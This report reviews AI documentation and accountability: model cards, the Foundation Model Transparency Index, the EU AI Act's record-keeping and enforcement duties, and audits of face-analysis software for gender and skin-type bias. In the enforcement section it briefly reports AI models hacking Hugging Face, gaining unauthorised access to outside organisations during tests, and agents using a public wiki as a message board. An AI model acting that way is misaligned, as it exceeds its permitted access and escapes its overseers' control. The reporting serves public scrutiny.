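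Bhat and colleagues counted any answer, even a superficial one, so these figures make the documents look better than they are. One card described its model as a "Dutch pre-trained BERT model" (BERT is a type of language model) but did not explain whether it suited news, reviews or social media. A company wrote that it had tried to avoid bias by leaving out demographic data, a precaution that had not been enough in Amsterdam. In a better card, the chip company Nvidia warned that its model for detecting people in images might fail on objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels or in dim light.

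The thin discussion of ethics may be partly due to the format, because the model card keeps the separate ethics section that Gebru and colleagues had dropped.

More recent findings are mixed. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) analysed 100 cards from the site and found that more than 90% covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics. About 60% named uses to avoid, and only about 20% covered interpretability, meaning how well people can understand how the model works. The rates for evaluation and uses to avoid are much higher than the earlier ones, but a sample of 100 chosen to span different types of model cannot establish a trend. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 models, in which only 14% disclosed their training datasets and 18% reported anything about bias. More popular models still seem to have better cards. *Learning From the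 Best* (2026) cites a study that rated cards from 0 to 5 and found better ones among the 1,000 most-downloaded models than among the 1,000 least-downloaded.

Few researchers have tested whether cards change what users do. Liang and colleagues tested this by adding detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. They compared downloads in the three weeks before and after the cards were added with those of 92 similar models, and found a moderate increase. However, downloads are a poor measure of informed choice, because a good card should sometimes persuade a reader not to use a model, which would look like a failure by this measure.

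### Cards written by language models

Each of those 42 cards took about 40 minutes to write. At that rate, documenting a site with tens of thousands of undocumented models would take a great deal of work, so researchers have turned to language models to write the cards. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) applies this approach to model cards, and *MetaGAI* (2026) provides a benchmark for comparing machine-written cards for models and datasets.

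Gebru and colleagues opposed automating datasheets because it would defeat the aim of making creators reflect. The objection is weaker for abandoned or badly documented models, whose makers were not going to reflect anyway. A Hugging Face employee wrote Liang and colleagues' 42 cards for other people's models, so those cards could inform users without any reflection by the developers.

Software already writes the environmental impact section of some model cards well. Liang and colleagues found 639 cards with this section, and in about 85% of them, model-building tools had inserted text automatically. These tools can estimate a model's carbon emissions because they run the training. But a language model drafting a card cannot recover a reason that nobody recorded, such as why the charity counted late cancellations as missed appointments, and a plausible guess would leave the reader worse off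 than a blank.

### Scoring the largest developers

The original model card predates general-purpose AI, and *EvalCards* (2025) criticises it for having no dedicated place for safety tests. The largest developers now often publish longer documents, called system cards, that cover safety tests and safeguards as well as the model, but the developers still decide what to include.

University researchers created the Foundation Model Transparency Index to judge developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build products, by a common standard. The third edition, described in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), has 100 indicators, each a question about something a company could disclose. Of these, 34 concern the resources used to build a model, such as data, labour and energy, 30 concern the model and its tests, and 36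 concern how people use it and with what effects. A company's score is the number of indicators on which it discloses enough information.

The team asks each company for a report on its main model. Seven of the 13 companies in the 2025 edition supplied one. For the other six, the team used AI agents to search for public information and checked the findings by hand. It also discusses the results with companies, which can clarify or add to what they have disclosed.

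| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 40 | 95 |

The fall from 58 to 40 does not by itself show that companies became less open, because the team substantially rewrote the indicators for 2025. It also made several of them harder to satisfy, according to the index's home page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). A company that disclosed the same facts in both years could have lost points.

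The list of companies changed too. Four were new in 2025: xAI and Midjourney, which scored 14 each, and Alibaba and DeepSeek, which averaged about 30 judging by the group averages that Wan and colleagues report. Without these four, the 2025 average would have been about 49, and the fall about 9 points instead of 18. (This is a rough comparison, since other companies had left the index.)

Some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used to train its model and the resulting carbon emissions, but in 2025 it disclosed none of these. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, while Amazon's fell by only 2 and Anthropic's by 5. All of them were scored on the new, harder indicators, so these alone cannot easily explain such large differences. However, Mistral did not submit a report in 2025, and companies that prepare their own reports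 tend to score higher.

The weakest areas in 2025 included training data, computing power and the effects of models after release. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test material. Without that information, readers cannot tell whether a high score reflects ability or test questions the model had already seen.

The index team is what Bovens calls a social forum. It cannot punish companies, but when it first asked them for reports in 2024, they published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Its influence seems limited, though. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the 2025 ranking, and Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid a very low score but see little benefit in a high one. The 2025 edition, which Wan and colleagues also published in a journal in 2026, appears to be the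 latest.

### Prompts, readers and penalties

Critics object that datasheets and model cards are vague, that hardly anyone can use them, and that developers face no consequences for writing bad ones. Researchers have worked mostly on the first problem. Bhat and colleagues built a tool called DocML that displays the sections of a model card beside the code as a developer works. It offers explanations and good examples, and warns of empty sections before the developer exports the card. It also links passages in the card to the code they describe for traceability, so that someone who changes one can find the other.

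They tested the tool on 16 people with experience of building models. All 16 first learned about model cards, and then each received a model with a poor card to improve. Three of the eight people with the tool added material on ethics, such as the model's use of race as an input, while none of the eight without it did. The result is promising, but a difference of three people could easily be due to chance.

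The tool did not make the cards more accurate. Bhat and colleagues had planted three errors in the card that contradicted the code. The group with the tool corrected nine of a possible 24, and the group without it corrected ten. Participants had only about an hour and were new to the tool, so longer use might help. But the experiment shows that a developer can fill in more of a card and still leave most of its mistakes uncorrected, which limits the card's value as evidence.

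To check a card's claims, someone would have to test the model independently. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites research that found a significant gap between the performance providers claimed and the performance others got from the models. The paper argues that cards serve developers better than the people who later use or regulate a model.

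Making the cards useful to different readers may be easier. *Interactive Model Cards* (2022) observed that model cards are written mainly for specialists, although many analysts without that training use language models in their work. The paper presents a card that lets readers try out the model as they read, and reports feedback from 30 people. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes presenting the same test results differently to different types of reader. A regulator and an engineer could then both find what they need, provided that the developer had disclosed it.

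Better templates do not create penalties for inadequate model cards. A website could refuse to host models without an adequate card, or a customer could refuse to buy them. Customers may already have some effect, since the three highest scorers in the 2025 index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all focus on selling to businesses. A business can ask for records before it signs a contract and choose another supplier if they are poor, but a loan applicant rejected by a model cannot do the same, because the bank chose the model.

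## The European Union's legal duties to keep and hand over records

A company that publishes a poor model card may lose a few careful customers, and since August 2026 one that keeps poor records of a general-purpose model has also risked a fine from the European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU). The Commission's power to impose fines comes from the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, five years after its expert group published the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The two texts address many of the same subjects, so comparing them is a fair test of the claim that principles can serve as a first draft of law.

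### Transparency from guideline to law

Transparency was one of seven requirements that the expert group derived from its four principles. The group divided it into traceability (documenting a system's data and methods), explainability (being able to account for its decisions) and communication (telling people that they were dealing with AI and what its limits were). The requirement was more specific than the lists of values in most guidelines, but following it was voluntary.

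The guidelines came with a draft checklist, which more than 350 organisations tried out. In July 2020 the group published a revised version, the *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, with questions a team could ask about its own system.

| Part of transparency | Guidelines (2019) | Assessment list (2020) | AI Act (2024, amended 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traceability | Document the data, its collection and labelling, and the algorithms | Can you trace which data the system used to reach a decision? | Providers of high-risk systems must record where training data came from and how they selected, labelled and cleaned it |
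| Explainability | Be able to explain the system's decisions and the human choices behind it | Did you explain the decisions to users, and do you ask whether they understand? | Providers must help deployers interpret the output; people can ask a deployer to explain some decisions that affect them |
| Communication | People have a right to know that they are dealing with AI | Do you tell users that they are not dealing with a person? | Providers must design chatbots so that users know they are dealing with AI |

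The Act differs from the assessment list more in enforcement than in the subjects it covers. A team that answered "no" to a question on the list had found a weakness but did not have to report or correct it. The Act specifies who is responsible for each record, which authority can demand it and the penalty for refusing. In Bovens's terms, the list gave developers a standard, and the Act added a forum and consequences. However, the Act has no direct equivalent of the list's question about whether users understand the explanations they get.

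### Records for high-risk systems

Under the EU's AI Act, a maker's duties depend largely on the system's purpose. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, and a larger class of high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, marking exams and credit scoring.

In the Commission's edition of the amended law, Article 11 requires the provider of a high-risk system to write technical documentation before it sells the system or puts it into use, and to keep it up to date. The documentation must show that the system meets the Act's requirements, and be clear enough for national authorities and notified bodies, the organisations that check certain products before sale, to assess whether it does. Small and medium-sized companies can use a simplified form.

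The minimum contents are in Annex IV, which has nine items. Some would be familiar to anyone who has read a datasheet or model card, such as the system's intended purpose and the origin of its training data, and the annex even uses the word "datasheets". Other items go further than most voluntary documents:

- the reasons for the main design choices, and any trade-offs the provider made to meet the Act's requirements;
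- test logs and test reports, which the people responsible must date and sign;
- the expected accuracy, both overall and for the particular groups on whom deployers will use the system;
- an account of why the chosen measures of performance suit the system;
- the changes the provider has made over the system's life, and its plan for monitoring the system after release.

Amsterdam's Smart Check would probably have counted as high-risk, since the Act covers systems that public authorities use to assess benefit claims. The city would have had to record the system's error rates for different groups and explain why its performance measures were appropriate. But Annex IV does not specify whether to equalise the false positive share or the false positive rate, and the city could have written an equally acceptable file for either choice. The law does require developers to give reasons for their idea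 of fairness, as defenders of detailed guidelines wanted.

Annex IV would have made more difference in Rotterdam, where nobody used the bias test that staff had written. An inspector can notice that a signed test report is missing without having a view on what fairness means.

Measuring accuracy by group can require data about people's ethnicity or health, which data protection law normally restricts. The AI Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data where strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the Act, extends this permission to deployers and to the makers of other systems and models.

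### Records for general-purpose models

Article 53 gives providers of general-purpose models four duties. They must document how they trained and tested the model, including the test results, and supply this documentation on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for these models. They must tell companies that want to build products on the model what it can and cannot do. They must have a policy for complying with copyright law. They must also publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used for training.

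Companies have to publish only the summary. The documentation for the authorities covers subjects on which the Foundation Model Transparency Index found companies most secretive, including training data and computing power, but the authorities must keep trade secrets confidential. A company could therefore comply fully with the Act and still score badly on the index. This arrangement is reasonable if the regulator has the skill and will to read what it receives, but it does little for researchers or journalists, who have done much of the checking so far.

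Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and other details, are exempt from the first two duties. The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. Providers of those models must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control as examples of these risks.

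The documentation duty is also flexible. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*, the contents should be appropriate to the model's size and risk profile. Providers can demonstrate compliance by following a code of practice until official standards exist, or by persuading the Commission that another method is adequate.

### Dividing the duties between provider and deployer

A company that has someone else develop a system is still its provider if it puts the system on the market or into service under its own name, according to the text of the Act that accompanies Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Putting a system into service includes using it oneself, so a city that builds its own welfare model is both provider and deployer, with the duties of both.

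More often, the duties are divided among several companies. Suppose a supermarket buys a program from a vendor to sort job applications, and the vendor built the program on another company's general-purpose model. Under Annex XII, the maker of the model must give the vendor details such as the tasks it suits, its architecture, and the type and origin of its training data. The vendor must write the Annex IV file and give the supermarket instructions for use. The supermarket must follow those instructions, assign competent people to oversee the program, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that it uses the program.

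This partly addresses Nissenbaum's problem of many hands, because each company has its own records to hand over. An investigator can compare the vendor's instructions with what the supermarket did. But the supermarket has no general right to see the vendor's full file, and a rejected applicant will normally see neither company's records, so both depend on an authority to examine the records. Other laws, such as the EU's Product Liability Directive, cover compensation for harm.

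Some deployers will also have to assess in writing how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights and send the results to a national authority. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is taking comments on a template until 15 January 2027.

The Act also divides the duty to tell the public about AI between providers and deployers. A provider must build the notice into a chatbot and put machine-readable marks in the images its system generates, while a deployer must label a deepfake it publishes. In an example from Gao (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a shop whose cameras analyse customers' emotions to show them advertisements must put up a sign saying so.

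### What applies now

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* includes the changes that the Omnibus made.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans; a duty concerning staff's knowledge of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Documentation, copyright policies and training summaries for general-purpose models |
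| 2 August 2026 | Notices about chatbots, deepfakes and emotion recognition; enforcement of the rules already in force |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marks from systems already on the market before August |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and welfare |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as surgical robots |

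Providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* gives the original dates for high-risk systems as 2 August 2026 for most of them and 2 August 2027 for those inside regulated products. The Omnibus delayed the duties by 16 months and 12 months respectively. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the first deadline, so companies that had prepared on time had done so earlier than necessary. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* says the delay covers the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, the requirements for the systems (including Article 11), and the duties of providers and deployers.

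The Omnibus also weakened a duty that already applied. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. The new version would be harder to enforce, because a company can take measures that achieve little.

### The Commission's new powers

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Under Article 91, it can demand a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It must give the legal basis and purpose of the request, a deadline, and the fines for a wrong or misleading answer. The Commission can also test a model, or require access to it for testing. It can order a company to reduce a risk, and if necessary to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

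WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) notes that the Commission can also fine a company for giving false, incomplete or misleading information, or for refusing access to a model. This makes a misleading answer to the Commission an offence in itself, while a misleading model card is at most evidence against its author.

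In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls informal technical discussions with providers its "first tool of choice" and says it will use formal powers, which include fines, when those discussions are not enough. Discussions can get information quickly from a willing company, but they happen in private, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the AI Office is pressing a company or accommodating it.

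The Omnibus widened the AI Office's role too. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, explains that the Office now has sole responsibility for AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, and for AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. In October the Commission published draft rules for those cases, which would set a five-year limit for imposing a fine. Certain investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years.

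### The first requests for information

Reports date the Commission's first use of these powers to 24 August, 29 August or 1 September. Its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, that the Commission had used them for the first time that week, which rules out the two later dates. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, gives the date as Monday 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The later dates probably come from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen wrote the following weekend and the Commission's public announcement on 1 September. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) mentions both.

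According to Euractiv, the Commission's requests required more than 30 companies to explain how they were complying with copyright rules. These included developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. The Commission also asked some developers of the most advanced models about safety, including how they protected their models from theft, how much access they gave to outside evaluators and how they monitored use after release. If a company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for failing to answer.

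The questions about safety followed two incidents that became public in July. OpenAI acknowledged that its models had hacked Hugging Face during security tests, and Anthropic said its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, also during testing. In September the Commission would not say whether either company had received a formal request. By October it had sent requests to both because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

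It is uncertain how far the Act covers these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether it applies to models that escape from a test. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but it does not exclude testing in real-world conditions. A test that reaches real computers by accident fits neither description well. The Commission has a stronger case for demanding records once the model is on the market, because the provider must then document how it tested the model. Even then, the incident itself would not necessarily be a breach.

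Cornelißen describes another difficulty, with the timing of companies' reports. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report after its agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board. The Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when the report arrived, so the public cannot judge whether OpenAI was late, although the Commission may know.

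Regnier also said that the Act was "fully enforced" and "not just a set of rules on paper anymore". The Act is not fully enforced, because the high-risk duties are postponed, but the second remark is fair for general-purpose models. In late November Uuk reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for further details, including how many incidents had occurred and what the companies had changed as a result. The Commission was still gathering information and had not yet judged either company.

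### How much the principles contributed

There is fairly good evidence that the guidelines shaped the law. In a 2020 white paper, the Commission said a main finding from organisations that had tried the draft checklist was that existing law in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability or human oversight. All three became requirements for high-risk systems. The Act's preamble also refers to the 2019 guidelines and repeats their seven headings. The guidelines gave officials a list of subjects, and the checklist trial helped them find the gaps.

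The AI Act only partly follows the expert group's guidelines. Environmental well-being was one of their seven requirements, but for high-risk systems the Act mostly leaves it to voluntary codes. Legislators also banned several practices outright, although the expert group had removed its "red lines" from the guidelines.

The AI Act adapts its enforcement mechanisms from EU law on products such as medical devices and toys, which already used technical files, conformity assessments and CE marks. Ethical principles did serve as a first draft for much of the Act's subject matter. They have a weaker claim to the provisions that hold companies accountable, because legislators could have borrowed those from product law without any ethics guidelines.

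Companies object mainly to the cost. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000 to an average high-risk system costing about €170,000, and that verification could add another €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of about 5% to 9% of the price. According to the Omnibus, the burden has been heavier than expected because technical standards and national authorities arrived late. If so, much of the extra cost comes from having to guess what the rules require, and governments and standards bodies could reduce it by preparing better, without removing any record-keeping requirements.

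The standards matter because the Act is still quite general. For instance, it requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a figure. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains that authorities will presume that a provider who follows the published standards has met the corresponding duties. Committees of technical experts will therefore do much of the specification that Mittelstadt found missing, years after the principles and the law were written. This is a good argument for some delay, but the delay also means that a requirement published in April 2019 will not bind the makers of hiring software until December 2027, and employers will keep using such software to reject people in the meantime.

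Critics on the other side worry about self-assessment. Most providers of high-risk systems for the listed uses will check their own compliance without a notified body. Uuk describes an open letter in which several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell object that the strictest duties for general-purpose models also depend on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. The Act gives the Commission the legal power to do much of this, so the complaint is mainly about staff, equipment and willingness. Self-assessment backed by inspections is better than a voluntary model card, but a company that never expects an inspection has little more reason to be accurate than before.

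National authorities are the weakest part of the arrangement. The AI Office has sole authority over general-purpose models (EP Think Tank, 2026), but national bodies will enforce most of the rules for high-risk systems. Governments were due to designate these bodies by 2 August 2025. By March 2026, according to Gao, only eight of the 27 member states had told the European Commission which body would serve as their single point of contact. The Commission had already cited late designations when it proposed the Omnibus in 2025, so the governments' delay helped to postpone the deadline for companies.

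## Audits of face-analysis software

Outsiders can test some AI products without waiting for a regulator to inspect the company. Several companies have sold online face-analysis software that estimates a person's age, gender or expression from a photograph the customer submits, so any customer can check how often the estimates are right. Researchers did this in 2017, and their audit is unusual because others later measured how the companies responded. Some of the same researchers then designed a way for companies to audit their own products before release.

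Face analysis differs from face recognition, which compares two photographs to judge whether they show the same person. Qiu, Albiero and colleagues (2021) complain in *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* that news reports on the first audit confused the two. That audit covered only one task, labelling a face as male or female.

### The first audit from outside

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a service of the Chinese company Megvii. Existing sets of test photographs did not suit their purpose because most of the people in them had lighter skin, 79.6% and 86.2% in the two sets they examined. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of one set.

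Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Governments publish these portraits under permissive licences, and the six parliaments have relatively many women. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type using the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to assess the risk of skin cancer. Buolamwini and Gebru counted the first three types as lighter and the last three as darker. They labelled each person as a man or a woman based on name, title and appearance, using only two categories because the audited products did. Each of the four resulting groups made up between 21% and 30% of the set.

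These are the proportions of each group that the products mislabelled in April and May 2017.

| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

IBM's product labelled about 94 of roughly 270 darker-skinned women as men, and about one of 385 lighter-skinned men as a woman. (The paper defines its error rate as the proportion of "female" labels that were wrong, but its totals only add up if the figures are the proportion of women labelled as men.) Splitting the results by gender alone or by skin type alone would have understated the problem. Face++ mislabelled 21.3% of all women and 16.5% of all darker-skinned people, but over a third of darker-skinned women.

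Poor photographs are unlikely to be the main cause of the errors. The portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting than the others, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the 437 South Africans, whose portraits were sharp and consistent and who included both darker- and lighter-skinned people. Microsoft's software mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in this group and no one else.

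The audit could not establish the cause. Darker skin may go together with face shapes or styles of hair and make-up that were rare in the training data, which the companies did not describe. Qiu and colleagues cite later research which found that skin type had little effect by itself and that face shape and make-up mattered more.

### What the named companies did next

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to the three companies on 19 December 2017, about seven weeks before the first press report. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 on new versions of all three products. It also tested products from two companies that the first audit had not named: Amazon and Kairos, a small seller of face-recognition software.

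| Company | Named in first audit | Error on darker women, 2017 | Error on darker women, 2018 | Error on lighter men, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% |

Face-analysis software was improving quickly anyway, so the comparison with Amazon and Kairos helps separate the audit's effect from general progress. General progress should have helped all five companies, but Amazon and Kairos were about as bad in 2018 as the three companies named in the audit had been in 2017. The named companies also improved most on the group that the audit had highlighted, and Microsoft and IBM referred to the audit when they announced their new versions. The auditors had chosen Microsoft and IBM largely for their market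 share, and Face++ to see whether a Chinese product would behave differently. If they had chosen the companies for their bad results, the improvement on a second test might have been due to chance.

The audit probably led to the repairs, but the comparison has several weaknesses. Nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved just as much from a worse start. The companies also differed in other ways. Kairos was small and may have lacked the money or data for a quick repair, although Amazon certainly had both. Kairos's founder had responded publicly to the first audit and said he cared about the problem, so knowing about it was evidently not enough for Kairos to fix it by August.

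The effect of publicity is also hard to separate from that of the private warning. IBM released its new version 66 days after the audit. If the count starts on 19 December, the release came two weeks after the first press report and one day before Buolamwini and Gebru presented their paper. IBM had probably started work before the story broke, perhaps because it knew that publication was coming or because nobody had shown it the problem before. A comparison with a company that received its results privately, with no prospect of publication, would have helped to separate the two effects.

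Finally, a company could have tuned its product to these photographs. The auditors had not released their set, but the paper contained enough detail for others to rebuild it. IBM did so and reported an error of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while the independent test found 17.0%. The figures differed mainly because IBM counted only the answers for which its software gave a confidence of at least 99%. If outsiders had been unable to run the test, the public would have had only IBM's lower figure.

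The auditors and the press were what Bovens calls a social forum, a type he doubted could impose consequences. They had no legal power over the companies, yet all three companies released new versions within about six months. Naming several competitors at once may have helped, since each could expect customers to compare it with the others.

### Later tests of the same products

Raji, Gebru and colleagues tested software from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai in October 2019 for *Saving Face* (2020). No earlier audit had covered Clarifai. They used 1,600 photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 from each of the four groups. The gap in gender-classification accuracy between the best and worst groups was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft, 0.5 for Amazon and 19.1 for Clarifai. Amazon had been among the worst performers until the follow-up audit named it, and had since released a new version. This strengthens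 the case that naming companies leads them to improve, although celebrity photographs may be easier to classify than portraits of politicians.

The same test found much larger gaps on age. Microsoft and Amazon were each about 29 percentage points less accurate for darker-skinned women than for their best group. Clarifai's gap was 11 points, partly because its accuracy was low for every group. The ages were estimates based on each photograph's upload date, so these figures are rougher than those for gender. Even so, they fit the suspicion in *Saving Face* that companies fix only the task on which auditors have tested them.

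*Saving Face* also questions whether gender labelling was worth repairing. Even accurate gender labelling excludes people who are neither men nor women, and can expose transgender people to harm. Repairs can also have drawbacks. IBM responded to the problem by building a more varied set of faces from Flickr photographs, without asking the people in them for consent.

In 2021, Qiu and colleagues retested Microsoft's and Amazon's software, along with a classifier they had trained themselves. They used the parliamentary portraits and a much larger collection of police mugshots, including nearly 25,000 of African-American women. The table gives the proportion mislabelled.

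| Classifier | Darker women in parliament | African-American women in mugshots | White men in mugshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 4.1% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Amazon | 3.3% | 7.1% | 0.5% |
| The researchers' own | 19.6% | 17.2% | 0.7% |

The researchers warn that the companies may by then have used the parliamentary portraits in training. Their own classifier, which had not been trained on the portraits, performed about equally well on the portraits and the mugshots. Microsoft's product did too, so its improvement appears to be real. Amazon's made about twice as many errors on the mugshots, which could mean it had been tuned to the portraits but could also have other causes. Both products were still far less accurate for African-American women than for white men. On the parliamentary portraits, Microsoft's highest error rate was now for darker-skinned men, at 6.6%, slightly above its 2017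 rate for that group.

Microsoft's error rate on darker-skinned women in parliament was also higher than the 1.5% measured in 2018, perhaps because the product had changed or the two teams treated undetected faces differently. *Two-Face* (2021) notes that audits of such products have given different results at different times, and recommends repeating them regularly. New tests can also reveal differences between groups that earlier tests did not compare. *My Kind of Woman* (2024) found that Amazon's score for labelling women correctly was 100% for those classed as attractive and about 89% for those classed as unattractive.

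The repairs did less for people whom the police might wrongly identify, because those errors depend on face recognition. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 recognition programs. It found that they wrongly matched two different people 10 to 100 times as often, depending on the program, when the faces were Asian or African-American as when they were white. In June 2020, IBM left the face-recognition market, Amazon suspended police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to the police until a federal law regulated the technology. Campaigners had cited the audits for two years by then, but the companies acted during nationwide protests over racism, so the audits were at most one cause.

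General-purpose models can now analyse faces too. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026) found that four such models labelled men and women about equally well, but three of the four classified skin tone correctly at most 5% of the time for people with the darkest skin. Outside audits now also cover image generators. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) measured gender and skin-tone bias in products from Google and OpenAI.

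### An audit from inside

An outside audit usually comes after a product has gone on sale, when it may already have harmed people. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposes that companies also audit products during development. A dedicated team of employees checks the product against the company's own ethical principles in five stages. Most of the researchers worked at Google, and they included Gebru as well as Raji, so they did not see internal audits as a replacement for outside ones.

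| Stage | Main documents | Who writes them |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Product requirements and a statement of principles; an ethical review and a social impact assessment | The product team writes the first two and the auditors the others |
| Mapping | A map of who works on the system; interview notes; a first list of possible failures | Mostly the auditors, with information from the product team |
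| Artifact collection | A checklist of required records; datasheets and model cards | The auditors write the checklist and the product team the rest |
| Testing | Test results; a chart ranking risks by likelihood and severity | The auditors |
| Reflection | A plan for reducing the risks; a file of all the records; a final report | Auditors and engineers write the plan together, and the auditors write the report |

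The paper follows an invented consulting firm, Company X, through audits for two clients. Happy-Go-Lucky, Inc. wants photo booths that take a picture when the customer smiles, and the other client wants a program to screen for child abuse.

In the scoping stage, the auditors ask whom each product could affect and how similar products have turned out. A faulty photo booth would mostly annoy or exclude customers, while a faulty screening program could lead to a child's death or break up a family.

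In the mapping stage, auditors record who contributed what, which would help a later investigator facing the problem of many hands. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering method in which a team lists the ways a product could fail and the consequences. The booth might not work for autistic people, or for people from cultures with different habits of smiling. The screening program could overwhelm staff with false alarms or miss a child in danger.

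The auditors then collect the records. The datasheet for the booth's training photographs shows that about 78% of the people in them were 45 or younger, and the model card warns against treating a smile as proof of happiness. If a record is missing, the auditors can write it themselves or, in some cases, require the product team to write it.

During testing, the auditors try to make each system fail, starting with the risks they ranked highest. They find that the smile detector works worse for some underrepresented groups, which conflicts with Company X's fairness principle. They test the screening program by varying details of made-up families to see whether it has learned to associate race or poverty with abuse.

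In the reflection stage, the auditors compare the results with the principles and discuss remedies with the engineers. For the booth, the engineers could retrain the detector on more varied faces, switch the smile trigger off by default and ask customers for permission to use it. Company X could then approve the project. The screening program is a harder case, and the company might suspend or cancel it.

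The EU's AI Act requires signed test reports, but Raji and colleagues do not require anyone to sign these or any of the other documents, and they do not give the auditors a veto. An ethics board can object during scoping, and missing records can prevent the audit from starting, but either would delay a launch only if the company required a completed audit before release. The final report goes to the company's leaders, who decide whether to launch.

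The framework also lacks a pass mark. Raji and colleagues ask how similar a product's accuracy must be across groups before a company can accept it, and suggest that the field could develop thresholds like those in safety engineering. Until it does, a manager who wants to launch can accept every finding in the audit report and still argue that the remaining accuracy gap is small enough. Company X's fairness principle gives the auditors a reason to look for the gap, but it would not determine whether the gap is small enough to launch.

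### Access and independence

Insiders can examine the training data, unfinished versions of the model and the engineers' reasons for their choices, and they can get a problem fixed before release. As outsiders, Buolamwini and Gebru could only submit photographs and count the errors. A Microsoft employee could have checked how many darker-skinned women were in the training data and perhaps found the cause of the errors.

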